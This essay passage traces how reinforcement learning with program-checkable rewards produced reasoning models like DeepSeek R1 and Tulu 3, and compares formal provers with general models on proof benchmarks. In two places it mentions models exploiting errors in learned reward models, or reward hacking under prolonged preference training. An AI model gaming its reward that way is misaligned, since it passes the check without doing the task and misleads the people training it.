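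Other parts of the system also came from work on human feedback. PPO needs a value function, and the team got the best results by initializing it from a reward model trained on preferences between answers. They also adapted other groups' software for running human-feedback training on many processors at once. A team with a working system for human-feedback training could switch to verifiable rewards fairly easily.

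Later work suggests that some of these parts were convenient but not essential. The KL penalty was meant to stop a model from exploiting errors in a learned reward model, which is less of a concern when the reward is an exact check. DeepSeekMath set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.04, and R1-Zero lowered it to 0.001. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* removed the penalty.

R1 also did not depend on GRPO in particular. Guo and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO on the MATH problems and found that PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings. After careful tuning, PPO did nearly as well, though GRPO still needed fewer computing resources.

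Preference rewards contributed little to R1's mathematical ability. The *Tulu 3* team had already found that adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward made results worse. Guo and colleagues used preference rewards for R1 only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. The helpfulness preferences came from another DeepSeek model, not from people. During that stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model answers ordinary requests, rose from 62.1 to 87.6 percent, while its AIME score rose only from 78.1 to 79.8 percent.

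Human feedback thus mainly contributed a way to run reinforcement learning on large language models, while the improvement in mathematics came almost entirely from rewards that a program could check.

### Does training on formal proofs improve ordinary reasoning?

Provers could also have influenced reasoning models more directly, if training on formal proofs made a model better at mathematics in general, but there is little evidence for this.

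Meituan's team compared *LongCat-Flash-Prover* with their general reasoning model on eight tests in ordinary language. The prover scored 0.4 to 2.6 points lower on six of them. On the 2025 AIME, for example, it scored 97.7 percent and the general model scored 99.6. It scored about half a point higher on the other two, the English and Chinese versions of the same problem set.

The team concluded that formal training had weakened the model's informal ability. But they compared two models from the same family, not one model before and after formal training. The prover started from an earlier version and trained on a different mixture of data, so it could have done worse because it had less practice on general problems, not because Lean did any harm. Either way, the comparison shows no sign that formal proofs helped.

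In 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language, so a system doesn't need to write in Lean to produce proofs at that level. These systems may still have benefited from formal proofs in training, since we can't tell from their scores what they learned from.

The evidence is better for transfer in the other direction, from general reasoning to formal proof. Meituan's team also tested general reasoning models on the same problems as specialised provers. The table shows the percentage of problems that each of five models solved with 32 attempts, writing whole proofs without help from Lean.

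| Model | Type | miniF2F | ProofNet | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General | 77.9 | 20.4 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | General | 65.6 | 35.0 | Not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 56.2 | 22.0 | 1.2 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B version | Prover | 88.1 | 22.0 | 6.7 |
| *LongCat-Flash-Prover* | Prover | 84.4 | 19.9 | 4.9 |

The team concluded that skill in formal proof does not readily emerge from general reasoning or coding ability. The miniF2F results fit that conclusion, but the ProofNet and PutnamBench results support it less clearly. Claude Opus 4.5 solved far more of ProofNet than either prover, and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved slightly more of PutnamBench than Meituan's prover did in this mode. The team warned that unstable connections to the commercial models may have lowered those models' scores.

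General models were already better than most specialised ones at translating problems into Lean. Within eight attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 produced an acceptable translation of 93.5 percent of the PutnamBench problems, compared with 85.9 percent for the best of the earlier specialised translators. (A language model judged whether each translation was faithful, so both figures may be too high.)

Those general models date from late 2025, and the gap has since narrowed or reversed. In 2026 a basic agent that combined Gemini with Lean's error messages solved nine Erdős problems, while AlphaProof's tree search alone solved none of them. In November Alpöge found the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, also a general model. Formal theorem proving now depends heavily on reasoning models.

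### Would it have happened anyway?

Training with exact rewards could begin without research on oversight. Xin and colleagues list work on provers from 2018 to 2023 that used several forms of reinforcement learning, commonly with a simple reward for completing a proof. PPO was a general algorithm before anyone applied it to language models. On this view, the method still needed a model that could find some correct answers by itself.

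DeepSeek's experience partly supports this. Guo and colleagues first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which made no meaningful progress on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion or more parameters improved substantially. But size was not the only factor. In another experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics, and it reached 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary instruction-trained version. The base model they started from came out before o1, so it could not have learned the method from o1's answers.

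Several groups arrived at the method at roughly the same time, as one would expect if stronger base models were the main requirement. *Tulu 3* appeared two months after o1, and R1 two months after that.

But these groups could draw on earlier research on training from human feedback. It offered guidance on how to run reinforcement learning on a large language model that writes thousands of words, while early provers offered little. *Tulu 3* built directly on that research, which is good evidence that it made the work easier, but not that the method depended on it. How much time it saved depends partly on whether someone else would have built the same tools. Companies had a commercial reason to do so even without any interest in safety, because training from human feedback also made chatbots more pleasant to use.

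There is a strong case that Tulu 3's training method developed alongside theorem provers rather than from them, because its developers trace it to other work. The case is weaker for R1. DeepSeek had a prover that learned from exact verdicts before it had a reasoning model that did, and the two projects shared authors, including Song. However, the *DeepSeekMath* team had already trained models on answers selected by a rule before V1.5 existed, and could have gone from there to R1 without Lean. Dated records of when Song first tried rule-based rewards for mathematics would do much to settle whether they did.
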